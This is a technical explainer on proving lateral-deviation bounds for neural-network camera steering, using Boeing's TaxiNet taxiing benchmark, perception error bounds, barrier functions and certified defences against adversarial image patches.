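# Verifying Camera-Based Steering in Closed Loop: From Perception Bounds to Limits on Lateral Deviation

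## The steering loop and what has to be proved

Camera-based steering uses images of the ground ahead to guide a vehicle automatically along a line. A neural network estimates the vehicle's position relative to the line from each image, and a controller turns that estimate into a steering angle. Some cars keep to their lane this way, and Boeing has built an experimental system that does the same for an aircraft taxiing along a centerline. Verifying such a system means proving ahead of time that the vehicle will never stray too far sideways, for every starting position and every image in some stated range, not just those covered by test runs.

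The steering runs in a closed loop, in which the image determines the steering, the steering moves the vehicle, and the new position determines the next image. An error of half a metre in one estimate may do no harm by itself, but it matters because it changes the vehicle's position and therefore the next image.

### The taxiing aircraft

Much of the work concerns one aircraft on one runway. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to simulate a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. A camera on the right wing takes one picture a second. From each picture, the network estimates the lateral deviation p, which is the sideways distance from the centerline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between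 the aircraft's direction and the centerline. Aviation papers call p the crosstrack error.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a steering law that later papers have kept:

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

Here φ is the steering angle, and the hats mark the network's estimates, as opposed to the true values. Engineers call this a proportional law, because the correction grows in proportion to the estimated error. The minus signs turn the aircraft back towards the line. Two further equations, the dynamics model, give the next position and heading from the present ones:

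p(next) = p + v Δt sin θ

θ(next) = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

The speed v is 5 m/s, and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 m. The length of one motion step, Δt, is 0.05 s in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024). The controller updates only once a second, so the aircraft makes twenty motion steps at each steering angle.

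Suppose the aircraft is 2 m off the line and pointing straight down the runway, and the network's estimates are exact. The law gives φ = −1.48°, a slight turn towards the line. Because v/L equals 1 per second, over the next second the heading changes by about 1.5° and the aircraft moves about 6 cm towards the line. At the next image, p is 1.94 m and θ is −1.5°. The heading term now opposes the position term and reduces the steering angle to about −0.8°, which keeps the aircraft from swinging far past the line.

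The gains in that example are almost certainly meant for angles in degrees, although the sources disagree. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, give the heading error in degrees. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use the same two gains but give it in radians. At p = 10 m with no heading error, the law gives −7.4, which is a mild turn in degrees but more than a full revolution in radians. If the estimates are perfect and arrive once a second, small deviations grow by more than half every second with all angles in radians, so the aircraft would swing off the runway even with a flawless camera. In degrees, they shrink by nearly a quarter each second. An earlier law by Julian and colleagues, who give headings in degrees,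 also supports this reading. It weights a metre of deviation the same as 1.9 degrees of heading, compared with 1.7 in the later law. Anyone who rebuilds the benchmark from the 2026 formulas therefore has to add a conversion.

### TaxiNet and TinyTaxiNet

Two quite different networks share the name TaxiNet, and a result for one is easy to read as a result for the other.

Boeing's full-size TaxiNet takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 input numbers. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, say it has 24 layers, five of them convolutional (layers that slide small filters across the image). TinyTaxiNet takes 128 grey pixels, in 8 rows of 16.

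Julian and colleagues introduced the small format so that verification software could handle the network quickly. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, shrank the picture to 128 by 256 pixels and converted it to grey. Then they divided it into 128 square boxes and kept one number per box, the average of its 16 brightest pixels. Last, they shifted all the values so that the mean was 0.5, which helps the network handle changes in lighting. Their network had three hidden layers with 32 ReLUs in all. A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, and the number of ReLUs largely determines how long an exact proof takes.

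The exhaustive proofs for the taxiing aircraft cover only the 128-pixel network, which reads images that are already cropped and averaged and has roughly 1/1,700 as many inputs as Boeing's 24-layer network. None of their results carry over to the larger network. You also can't tell from the name TaxiNet alone which system a paper means. Chakraborty and Bansal use it for their running example, which combines 360 by 200 colour images with the Cessna and the steering gains from the small-network proofs.

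### The same loop on a road

Cai and colleagues write the loop in a form that fits any vehicle of this kind:

x(next) = D(x, C(P(x, e)))

The state x describes the vehicle's situation. For the aircraft, it consists of p and θ. The camera P produces an image from x and the environment e, which includes the light, the weather, the wear of the paint and everything else in view. C is the network together with the steering law, and D is the dynamics model.

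The same equation describes a lane-keeping car with almost no change. The state is the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, P is a camera facing the road, and C contains a lane-detection network such as LaneNet instead of TaxiNet. D and e differ because the road bends, which changes the heading error even when the wheels point straight ahead, and because other traffic can hide the markings. The margins are also tighter, since a car just under 2 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has less than a metre to spare on each side. The property to be proved is still a limit on sideways distance that must hold while the loop runs.

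### Staying off the edge, and settling near the centre

Katz and colleagues state two properties for the aircraft. The edge property is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, which they take to mean that |p| never exceeds 10 m. The settling property is that the steering brings the aircraft towards the centre and keeps it there.

The distance limit in the edge property varies from paper to paper. Păsăreanu and colleagues, using limits from their industrial partner, set it at 8 m and also require the heading error to stay within 35°, because the aircraft would be hard to manoeuvre beyond that. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was far stricter, with TaxiNet always tracking the centerline to within 1.5 m. A proof that the aircraft stays within 10 m is useful but falls far short of that requirement.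 For comparison, the average error of TaxiNet's position estimates was 1.185 m on the images that Păsăreanu and colleagues used.

Whether either property holds also depends on where the aircraft starts. Cai and colleagues test the settling property from every p between −10 and 10 m and every θ between −10° and 10°. The edge property cannot hold from all of those states, because an aircraft at p = 10 m that points 10° outward is 4 cm over the limit after 0.05 s, whatever the network outputs. So a useful result for the edge property is usually a map of the starting states from which the aircraft is safe.

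The length of time a proof covers also matters. Akinwande and colleagues set up the taxiing benchmark with a 16-second window, or about 80 m of runway at 5 m/s, and no goal that the aircraft has to reach. The benchmark therefore covers the edge property for a limited time, but not the settling property. A proof of settling is more useful because it can remove the time limit.

Simulated runs suggest that the small network does well in ordinary conditions. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations, 100 under each of four cloud conditions, starting from random positions up to 5 m off the line and headings up to 20° off. After 20 seconds, the average deviation was 0.29 m and the largest was about 1 m. They did not treat these results as a guarantee, and pointed out that real taxiways have skid marks, reflective puddles, and spots of paint.

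### Reachable sets, over-approximations and invariant sets

To check all runs at once, verification tools compute with sets of states instead of single states. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the vehicle could be in at that time, from any allowed start and under any allowed sequence of environments. If none of the reachable sets touches the region beyond the edge, the edge property holds for the period they cover.

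As a toy example, consider a cart that can only shift sideways. Once a second, its controller moves it towards the line by half its estimated distance from the line, and the estimate may be wrong by up to 0.5 m either way. The cart's next deviation is therefore half the present one, give or take up to 0.25 m. If the cart starts anywhere between 2 and 4 m to the right of the line, the reachable set runs from 0.75 to 2.25 m after one second and from 0.125 to 1.375 m after two.

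A cart between −0.5 and 0.5 m can never leave that stretch, because half of 0.5 is 0.25, and adding the worst error of 0.25 gives 0.5 again. Such a stretch is called an invariant set. Finding an invariant set near the centerline, and showing that the vehicle ends up in it, proves the settling property with no time limit.

For a real network, the exact reachable set usually cannot be computed in practice, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and may be larger. Suppose the tool for the cart can only store whole metres and always rounds outward. After one second it records 0 to 3 m instead of 0.75 to 2.25 m, and after two seconds it records −1 to 2 m. The third second gives −1 to 2 m again, so the calculation has converged. The result is sound, because the cart does stay within 2 m of the line from then on. The cart also stays within 1.5 m from two seconds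 onward, but the tool cannot confirm this because its rounded set extends to 2 m. A "safe" result from an over-approximation can therefore be trusted, but an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm.

The aircraft's sets are regions in the plane with axes p and θ, and the steering error is now whatever error the network makes on any image the camera can produce, rather than a simple 0.5 m. The definition used by Cai and colleagues also lets the environment change freely from one step to the next, including in ways that would not happen on a real runway. This keeps the guarantee conservative and adds another source of false alarms.

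### Why single images do not settle it

Software for proving properties of neural networks already exists, and the obvious plan is to run it on recorded runway images. This usually produces a per-frame certificate, which is a proved statement about the network's output on one image, or on a defined set of images, at one moment. In the standard form, given by Julian and colleagues, the certificate guarantees that if each pixel of a recorded image changes by less than δ, the output changes by less than ε.

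The guarantee is valid, but it does not bound the aircraft's position. First, it compares the network's output with its own output on the unaltered image. If that original estimate is 2 m off, the certificate shows that the estimate stays about 2 m off when the pixels change a little. Second, it covers only the neighbourhood of the recorded image. When the aircraft moves half a metre sideways, the centerline falls on different pixels, and some of those pixels may change by much more than δ, so the new image can lie outside every certified neighbourhood. Third, it covers only one moment. Julian and colleagues note that this kind of robustness does not establish how large a disturbance the system can safely tolerate, since that depends on how the steering responds to the error over many steps. Chakraborty and Bansal point out that errors of equal size can also differ widely in their consequences.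 In their example of a fast drone, a wrong estimate near a wall is far worse than the same one in an empty hallway.

More certificates would improve coverage, but no number of recorded images closes the gap completely. The property to be proved is that the steering is good enough for every p and θ in some region and for every image the camera could take there. Because the network receives only pixels, a tool needs a description of the set of images possible at a given position to check this property, and nobody has an equation for that set. Păsăreanu and colleagues stress that one position corresponds to many images, because light, weather and temporary sensor faults all alter the picture. In the taxiing example, the distance travelled along the runway also alters it.

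The tool also cannot avoid the problem by covering every possible array of pixels. With 256 shades of grey there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible 8-by-16 arrays, and nearly all of them are noise that no camera on a runway would record. A noise image has no true position, so there is no correct output to compare the network's output with. A property that required the aircraft to stay on the runway whatever arrays the network received would almost certainly be false, and its failure would reveal little about real taxiing.

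Camera-based steering differs from the control problems that verification already handles fairly well because the map P from state to image is missing. When a neural network receives the position and heading directly, as Akinwande and colleagues observe, the sensor in the equations simply returns the state, and a tool can follow sets of states around the loop. With a camera, verification needs a stand-in for P. Katz and colleagues trained a generative model to produce runway images from p and θ, and other groups have used the geometry of the scene, measured error bounds or tables of error probabilities. Each proof covers the loop with the stand-in, and it holds for the real vehicle only as far as the stand-in matches the real camera and scene.

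## How a bound on each frame becomes a bound on lateral deviation

A proof about the whole loop can start from a perception error bound, which limits the difference between the estimated and true position and heading. Unlike a per-frame certificate, this bound applies to a vehicle state, so at a given position and heading the estimate is off by no more than a stated amount, whatever image the camera takes. The proof then doesn't need to model the camera or the network. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats the network's output as the true value plus an error, so it needs only the dynamics model, the steering law and a limit on the error. Perception contracts similarly specify a range of allowed outputs for each state.

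### The induction

Mathematical induction extends the error limit from one frame to the whole run. The argument requires a set of states that includes the starting state. The error limit must hold at every state in the set, and any error within the limit must lead from there to another state in the set. The first image then gives an error within the limit, so the vehicle is still in the set when the camera takes the second image. The same reasoning applies to each later image, so the vehicle never leaves the set.

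The error limit has to hold at every state the loop can reach, which may be a larger region than the tests covered. The toy cart, for example, closes half its estimated distance each second and has an invariant set from −0.5 to 0.5 m. Suppose engineers measured the 0.5 m limit on its errors only within 0.25 m of the line, because the cart stayed there during their tests. A cart at 0.25 m can move to 0.375 m in one step, where they have no measurements. If the error there is 2 m, the next step can take the cart to 1.19 m, so the proof fails even though every measurement was correct.

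Test runs of a system that works well tend to leave this gap because they contain few images taken far from the line. Closing it requires choosing the set first and then establishing the error limit everywhere in it, including at states the vehicle would reach only after a series of unlucky errors.

### How far off centre the aircraft can get

For the taxiing aircraft, let e_p be the largest position error in metres and e_θ the largest heading error in degrees. Suppose first that both errors stay constant at their limits and push the same way. The aircraft drifts until it points straight down the runway and the steering angle is zero. Setting φ to zero in the steering law gives the deviation at which it settles:

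|p| = e_p + (0.44/0.74) e_θ ≈ e_p + 0.59 e_θ

With errors of 1 m and 2°, the aircraft settles about 2.2 m off the line.

An error that changes over time might do more harm than a constant one, just as well-timed pushes send a swing higher than a steady push does. To check this, we can replace sin θ and tan φ with the angles themselves, which is accurate for small angles. The loop is then linear, so the deviation at any moment is the sum of the effects of all earlier errors. With the timing used by Cai and colleagues, one degree of wrong steering for one second moves the aircraft 4 cm off the line by the end of that second. Even with perfect estimates from then on, the deviation grows to 11, 14 and 15 cm over the next three seconds before it fades. After about 25 seconds, the aircraft crosses the line by a fraction of a millimetre. Engineers call this sequence of deviations the impulse response.

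In the worst case, every past error has the sign that makes its present effect add to the others, so the worst-case deviation is the sum of the absolute values of the impulse response. The sum is 1.355 m per degree of wrong steering, compared with 1.351 m for a constant error. The ratio is 1.003 with steering updates once a second, and it would be 1.009 if the aircraft steered continuously. The loop therefore has almost no swing to exploit, and the bound for errors that vary in any way at all is

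|p| ≤ 1.003 (e_p + 0.59 e_θ)

Errors of up to 1 m and 2° make the steering wrong by up to 1.62°, so the bound is still 2.2 m. It applies to an aircraft that starts on the line and pointing along it. Any other start adds a deviation that shrinks toward zero as the aircraft settles. The same method limits the heading to about 5.7°, and at angles of that size the linear formulas are off by less than half a percent. A formal proof would have to account for that error. It would also need the limits of 1 m and 2° to hold at every combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach within these bounds.

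A deviation of 2.2 m is well inside the runway edge at 10 m, but it exceeds Boeing's requirement of 1.5 m and the 2 m that *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) gives as the maximum acceptable offset in a similar taxiing application. To guarantee a deviation of at most 1.5 m with a heading error of up to 1°, the position error would have to stay below about 0.9 m on every image.

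Feedback keeps the bound finite because the controller steers the aircraft back as its deviation grows. If we instead add up how far a 1.62° steering error turns the aircraft each second, with no correction, the calculated path passes the 10 m edge after about 12 seconds and is 18 m off after 16. The calculated deviation keeps growing however small the error is, so this method can't prove that the aircraft stays on the runway indefinitely.

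The bound is still pessimistic when errors change sign often. A 1 m position error that switched sides at every frame would move the aircraft only about a centimetre, because each wrong turn would cancel the one before. A per-frame limit doesn't constrain the sign of the error, so the proof has to allow for a constant bias. Such a bias is plausible for a camera, since consecutive images show nearly the same paint in nearly the same light.

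### Errors that grow away from the line

So far the error limits have been the same everywhere. A network may well be less accurate far from the line, where it has seen fewer training images. Suppose the heading estimates are exact and the position error is at most R + S|p|, where R is the error on the line and S is the extra error per metre of deviation. Write G for the factor of 1.003. The largest deviation then has to satisfy

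|p| ≤ G (R + S|p|), which gives |p| ≤ G R / (1 − G S)

This works only if GS is less than 1, a requirement known as a small-gain condition. GS measures how much of a deviation returns as new deviation after one pass through the network and the controller. With R = 0.5 m, the bound is 0.72 m if S = 0.3 and more than 5 m if S = 0.9.

At S = 1 there is no bound, because the error could be exactly −p. The network's estimate would then place the aircraft on the line wherever it really was, and the controller would straighten the heading but never bring the aircraft back to the line. Changing the steering gains can't fix this, because G is at least 1 for any choice of gains. A constant error of e_p leaves the aircraft e_p off the line under any controller that steers the estimate to zero. Lowering the weight on heading would reduce the 0.59 e_θ part of the bound, but it would also reduce the damping,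 which raises G.

### A theorem for learned perception

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of this kind for learned perception. It measures distance from the nearest state in the training data rather than from a centerline. The proof has two halves that depend on each other.

One half limits the error near the training data. If the network's error at the training states is at most R, and the error changes by at most S per unit of distance within a radius r of them, then the error at distance d is at most R + S d. The other half limits the distance. If the vehicle would pass within a distance D of the training states with perfect estimates, then perception errors can add at most G times the largest error. G is again the sum of the absolute impulse response, which they call the L1 norm. Put together, the distance from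 the training data never exceeds

(D + G R) / (1 − G S)

as long as this number is no larger than r. That last condition is the induction again, because the error limit has to cover every place the vehicle can reach. In the taxiing example, with D = 0, R = 0.5 m and S = 0.3, the vehicle may stray 0.72 m from the training states. If engineers had checked the slope S only out to 0.6 m, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

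(Anyone who reuses the paper's formula for the largest perception error should check the numerator. It appears in print as D + R, while the derivation gives S D + R.)

Dean, Matni and colleagues show that the small-gain condition cannot be dropped in general, even though arguments that rely on such a condition are often too cautious. For a class of loops in which a constant error is the worst error, they construct a perception error with slope S that destabilises the loop as soon as the condition fails. The taxiing loop almost belongs to this class, since its worst-case and constant-error responses differ by only 0.3 percent.

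The assumptions are harder to meet. The dynamics have to be linear and known, which is nearly true of the aircraft at small angles. The main result also requires each state to have exactly one image. According to the paper, many of its results extend to image noise that has only a limited effect on the network, such as random pixel noise or sparse occlusions. On a real runway, though, one position and heading can give very different images. Whatever causes the differences would have to be included in the state and covered by the training data.

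The other difficulty is estimating the slope S. The paper does this by sampling many points around each training state, taking the steepest change observed and adding a safety margin. The margin depends on a second constant, which limits how abruptly the error can change between samples. The paper acknowledges that bounds of this sort tend to contain constants that nobody can measure in practice. It also points out that data collected with one controller may not represent what the camera sees under a new one.

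The experiments used 800 by 600 pixel dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. The controller set the vehicle's acceleration directly in two dimensions, so the vehicle did not steer like a car. One of the perception systems was a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images. Over 200 runs, controllers designed with the robustness condition kept the vehicle near the training data, while standard controllers let it drift away until perception failed. These results support the mechanism behind the theorem, but they don't prove that its guarantee holds in CARLA, because the slopes were estimated from samples.

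### Barrier functions that allow for estimation error

Another approach keeps the usual controller and overrides it only when its command would be dangerous. It uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller may let h fall, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks to zero at the edge.

For example, suppose the cart can move sideways at any speed and the edge is 10 m from the line. The remaining distance is h = 10 − x, and the filter limits the outward speed to h/2 metres per second. At 8 m, the cart may move outward at 1 m/s. If the cart is at 9 m but the camera estimate is 8 m, the filter still allows 1 m/s, which is twice the correct limit of 0.5 m/s.

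Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the rule so that it holds for every true state consistent with the estimate. If ε is the largest estimation error and u the command, the rule becomes

(rate of change of h at the estimated state) − ε (A + B|u|) ≥ −α(h at the estimated state)

Here α is the function that sets how fast h may fall, and A and B bound how quickly the terms of the original rule can change with the state. For the cart, A is 0.5 and B is zero, so the rule treats the edge as ε closer than estimated. With ε = 1 m and an estimated position of 8 m, the permitted speed is 0.5 m/s, which is still safe if the cart is actually at 9 m. B matters when the effect of a command depends on the state, because an error in the state estimate can then make a large command harmful.

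An aircraft needs a more complex h because steering changes its heading first and its position only later. A rule based on distance alone therefore does not directly limit the steering angle. One solution is to combine distance and heading in h, so that the permitted outward heading angle shrinks as the aircraft nears the edge. For a two-wheeled Segway, h combined pitch angle and pitch rate in the same way.

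Their theorem states that the safe set is invariant under any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the tightened rule. It assumes that an image and a state determine each other uniquely, that the error limit holds throughout the safe set, and that the limits A and B are valid. It also assumes that a permitted command always exists, which may not be true when ε is too large.

In a simulation, a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the Segway's position and pitch. The Segway left the safe set under an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside it under the robust filter, which was set for errors of up to 0.2. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly over the limit, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run. The constants were also estimated by sampling a grid. The run is a useful demonstration, but its safety did not follow from proved bounds.

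Later work deals with several of these gaps. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) address whether a safe command exists. They keep the vehicle in states from which a known backup controller would bring it to a small invariant set within a fixed time, without leaving the safe region. In their simulation, with a constant position error of 0.4 m, the version without the error margin left the safe region after three seconds. They also ran the robust version on a physical Segway with a stereo camera. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines backup controllers with limits on both the commands and the estimation error, and proves that a controller using only the estimated state keeps the true state safe.

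Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, point out that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist even where an ordinary one does. They add a margin that depends on how strongly the command affects h, and the designer can choose it without an error bound. The original safe set stays invariant under small errors, and a larger set stays invariant under bigger errors. Calculating the size of that larger set still requires an error bound. A function with this margin is guaranteed to exist only when commands are unlimited, so the guarantee does not cover steering, where the angle is limited.

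*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) reports a hardware test in which a robot combined camera and motion-sensor data, and the uncertainty of its estimates varied as it moved. A fixed margin made the robot brake early and track its path less closely. The robot behaved unsafely with a margin that did not follow the changing uncertainty, and stayed safe with one that did. The estimator calculated the uncertainty, so the result depends on those calculations being right.

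These barrier rules assume that the controller acts continuously, but the taxiing controller updates once a second. In that time, an aircraft pointing 10° outward moves 0.87 m towards the edge. In a Segway simulation, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) found that an ordinary barrier filter worked at 40 updates a second and failed at 20. A 30-millisecond delay also made it fail. A barrier rule for the taxiing aircraft would need an extra margin for everything that can happen between images.

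### One wholly wrong frame

All of these guarantees assume that the error never exceeds its limit. Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead when a single bad image makes the controller steer 10° to one side. To cause this, the network would have to misjudge the position by about 7.6 m and the heading by 10° in the same direction.

During that second, the aircraft moves about 0.44 m sideways and turns about 10°. The turn causes most of the deviation, because even if every later estimate is perfect, the aircraft keeps moving outward while the controller straightens it. It reaches about 1.5 m from the line some three seconds after the bad second ends, then returns. If ordinary errors of up to 1 m and 2° continue throughout, their effect adds to this, and the total deviation is at most 3.7 m.

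So one bad frame moves the aircraft sideways by the full 1.5 m that Boeing allows, but doesn't take it off the runway. Two in a row would move it about 3 m, and eight or nine in a row, all in the same direction, would bring it to the runway's edge at 10 m. Deliberate tampering, which patch certificates are meant to rule out, could cause such a run of bad frames, because a sticker or a painted mark can stay in view for many frames.

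### Bounds that hold only with some probability

Error limits measured from data usually hold only with some probability, such as 99 percent per frame. The simplest way to extend such a limit to a whole run is the union bound. The chance that at least one frame breaks the limit is at most the sum of the chances for each frame. In a 16-second run at one frame a second, that sum is 16 percent, so the limit holds throughout with a probability of at least 84 percent. At 20 frames a second, the same run has 320 frames, so the sum is 320 percent and the union bound guarantees nothing.

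The union bound doesn't assume that frames are independent, which helps because the same puddle or shadow can spoil many images in a row. Even if the frames were independent, the chance that all 320 frames in the longer run would be good is only about 4 percent.

To guarantee that the limits hold for the whole run with 99 percent probability, the limit on each of the 320 frames would have to hold with 99.997 percent probability. Geng and colleagues note that limits set this way become too conservative to be practical as runs get longer. With the usual rule for setting a limit separately at each step, engineers would also need about 32,000 recorded runs to get any finite value. Trajectory-wide conformal bounds treat each run as a single sample, so they avoid splitting the 1 percent chance of failure between frames.

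The union bound treats a single bad frame as a complete failure, so accounting for how the loop responds to bad frames can also give a tighter bound from the same 99 percent. Suppose a bad frame never causes a steering error of more than 10°. In the linearised loop, each bad frame then adds at most 1.5 m to the 2.2 m that ordinary errors can cause, so an aircraft that starts on the line can't reach 10 m without at least six bad frames. The expected number in 16 frames is 0.16, so the chance of six or more is at most 0.16/6, or about 2.7 percent, even if bad frames tend to cluster. At 20 frames a second, a bad frame lasts only 0.05 seconds and adds at most 7 cm, so it would take more than 110 of them to reach the edge. The expected number is now 3.2, and the chance of leaving the runway is at most 2.8 percent.

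The aircraft therefore stays on the runway for 16 seconds with a probability of at least about 97 percent at either frame rate. The union bound guarantees only 84 percent at one frame rate and gives no useful guarantee at the other. But the stronger bound requires the 99 percent limit to hold out to the runway edge, because bad frames can move the aircraft well beyond the 2.2 m that ordinary errors allow.

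## Certificates against tampered images and what they leave open

The bounds on lateral deviation require a limit on the perception error at every state the vehicle can reach. An attacker who alters the camera image or sticks something on the road will try to push the error past that limit. Researchers have developed per-frame certificates against such tampering, mostly for image classifiers rather than networks that estimate a position. Some cover tiny changes to every pixel, and others cover any change within a small patch.

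### Small changes to the whole image

The simplest certificate uses a network with a small Lipschitz constant L. Changing the image by ε changes the output of such a network by at most Lε. The usual measure of ε is the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, with black as 0 and white as 1. If the network outputs a position, the certificate directly limits the position error. For example, if the estimate for the clean image is 0.5 m off and L is 2 m per unit, a change of size 0.1 can make the estimate at most 0.7 m off.

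Many lane detectors label every pixel instead, a task called segmentation. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses Lipschitz constants to limit how many labels an attacker can change. The network gives each pixel a score for every class. Divide the top class's lead by √2 L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and the result is a radius within which no change to the image can flip that pixel's label. An attacker who can change the image by at most ε can flip several pixels at once only if the squares of their radii add up to no more than ε². If ε is 0.1 and every pixel has a radius of 0.02, the attacker can flip at most 25 pixels.

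On 1024 by 1024 street images from the Cityscapes dataset, the method guarantees that an average of 81.8 percent of pixels keep a correct label when ε is 0.1, and it takes about 0.1 seconds per image. Massena and colleagues compare it with randomized smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of the image and keeps the labels that clearly occur most often. On a different network, smoothing certified 83.1 percent of pixels but took about a minute per image. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) developed that method in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, and their model abstains where several classes meet. Those areas probably include the edges of lane markings, which are very important for finding the lane.

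A change of size 0.1 is also very small. Spread evenly over the three million colour values in such an image, it changes each value by about 1/70 of one brightness level out of 256. An error of one level in every value has a size of 7. A sticker that covers 1 percent of the image and changes each value under it by half the full range has a size of about 89. So these certificates don't cover a sticker on the road, or even ordinary camera noise in the worst case.

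### Patches

A patch certificate covers any change an attacker makes to the pixels inside a rectangle of limited size, anywhere in the image, but no changes outside it. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced Demasked Smoothing, a defence that provides such certificates and works with any segmentation network.

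The stronger version of the defence, certified recovery, divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked copies. Each column stays visible in exactly one copy. An inpainting model fills in the hidden columns, and the segmentation network labels all five results. Each pixel then gets the label with the most votes. Because a patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, it can affect at most two copies. If all five agree on a pixel in the clean image, at least three still agree after the attack, so the label can't change.

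A vehicle receives the image only after any tampering, but the argument also works starting from the tampered image. If all five copies of a tampered image agree on a pixel's label, at least three copies of the clean image would have given the same label. The attacker can destroy the agreement, but can't make all five copies agree on a label that the system would not have given the clean image. That label may still be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that the tampering didn't change it.

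Certified detection gives a weaker guarantee. The system compares its ordinary segmentation of the image with segmentations of copies in which a strip has been masked and filled in. The strips overlap enough that one always hides the whole patch. If a pixel in the clean image gets the same label in the ordinary segmentation and in every copy, the patch can't change that ordinary label without causing a mismatch, which raises an alert.

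Yatsura and colleagues report these results for their best network on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes:

| | Detection, patch of 1% of the image | Recovery, patch of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| Certified share of large classes, such as road | 57.3% | 41.3% |
| Certified share, averaged over all classes | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| Cost on clean images | False alerts on 20% of correctly labelled pixels | Overlap with the true regions falls from 53% to 25% |

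Lane markings are thin and cover few pixels, so the average over all classes is probably a better guide to them than the figure for road. A patch can hide a small object completely, and then no method can recover it.

The certificate requires a limit on the patch's size in the image, but that size grows quickly as a vehicle approaches the patch. When the distance to a small flat sticker on the road halves, the sticker looks twice as wide and four times as tall, so its area in the image grows about eightfold. A sticker that fills 0.5 percent of the image at 20 m therefore fills about 4 percent at 10 m. The recovery results get steadily worse as the patch grows to 2 percent. Recovery was also too slow for the taxiing controller, which needs an estimate every second. Processing 2,000 images took about 1.2 hours on five GPUs, or roughly 2 seconds per image.

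There appears to be no newer patch certificate for segmentation. Recent work has concentrated on classification, where the network gives the whole image one label. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin et al., 2026) improves certified accuracy by up to 13.4 percent over PatchCleanser, an earlier masking defence. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei et al., 2025) extends certified detection to images that the classifier gets wrong or labels inconsistently under different masks. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that already contain a patch.

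These methods don't transfer easily to lanes. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), for example, an image is certified if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks from a set. A sign can still be recognisable when part of it is hidden, but a segmentation network also has to label the hidden pixels. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) uses a small second network to check detected lanes, but it provides only experimental evidence, not a guarantee.

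### From a certified lane mask to a steering error

A segmentation certificate guarantees the labels of some pixels, but the others could take any label. To use it in a closed-loop proof, engineers would have to work out every line that the lane-fitting step could produce from the possible labelings. The resulting range of offsets and headings can serve as the perception error bound.

In this example with invented numbers, an aircraft is on the centerline and pointing along it. Its software converts the camera image to a view from above and fits a line using two rows of pixels, 5 m and 15 m ahead. Each row has 21 pixels, each 10 cm wide, with the true line in the middle. The software averages the positions of the pixels labelled as paint in each row, then draws a straight line through the two averages.

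In each row, the certificate covers 15 pixels, the middle one as paint and the other 14 as bare ground. The six uncertified pixels lie 10, 20 and 30 cm from the middle on either side. To push the average as far right as possible, the attacker makes the network label the pixels at 20 and 30 cm on the right as paint. The average of 0, 20 and 30 cm is 16.7 cm, so each row can be off by up to 16.7 cm in either direction.

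Extending the fitted line back to the aircraft gives a position error of up to 0.33 m and a heading error of up to 1.9°. If the same limits held at every state the aircraft could reach, the deviation bound for the linearised loop would be about 1.5 m. This bound is too pessimistic because both errors come from the same two points. The heading error is largest when the near and far points are off to opposite sides, and the position error then partly cancels it in the steering law. Considering the two errors together gives limits of 0.59° on the steering error and 0.8 m on the deviation.

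Now suppose each row still has six uncertified pixels, but four of them lie 60 to 90 cm to the right and the other two are next to the middle. The attacker can then shift each average by 60 cm, and the deviation bound rises to 1.8 m even with the errors considered together. In both cases 71 percent of the pixels are certified, but only the first bound meets Boeing's requirement of 1.5 m. The share of certified pixels therefore doesn't determine the deviation bound, which also depends on where the uncertified pixels are and how the fit uses them.

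Experiments on lane detectors show a similar mismatch. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tested four types of detector against three physical attacks. The type that was most robust by the usual lane-detection scores was the least robust when the test included driving.

A certificate could in principle be stated in metres. Massena and colleagues use a definition of worst-case performance that works with any performance measure, so the distance between the fitted and true lanes could replace pixel accuracy. But they calculate only label-based measures, such as the share of correct pixels.

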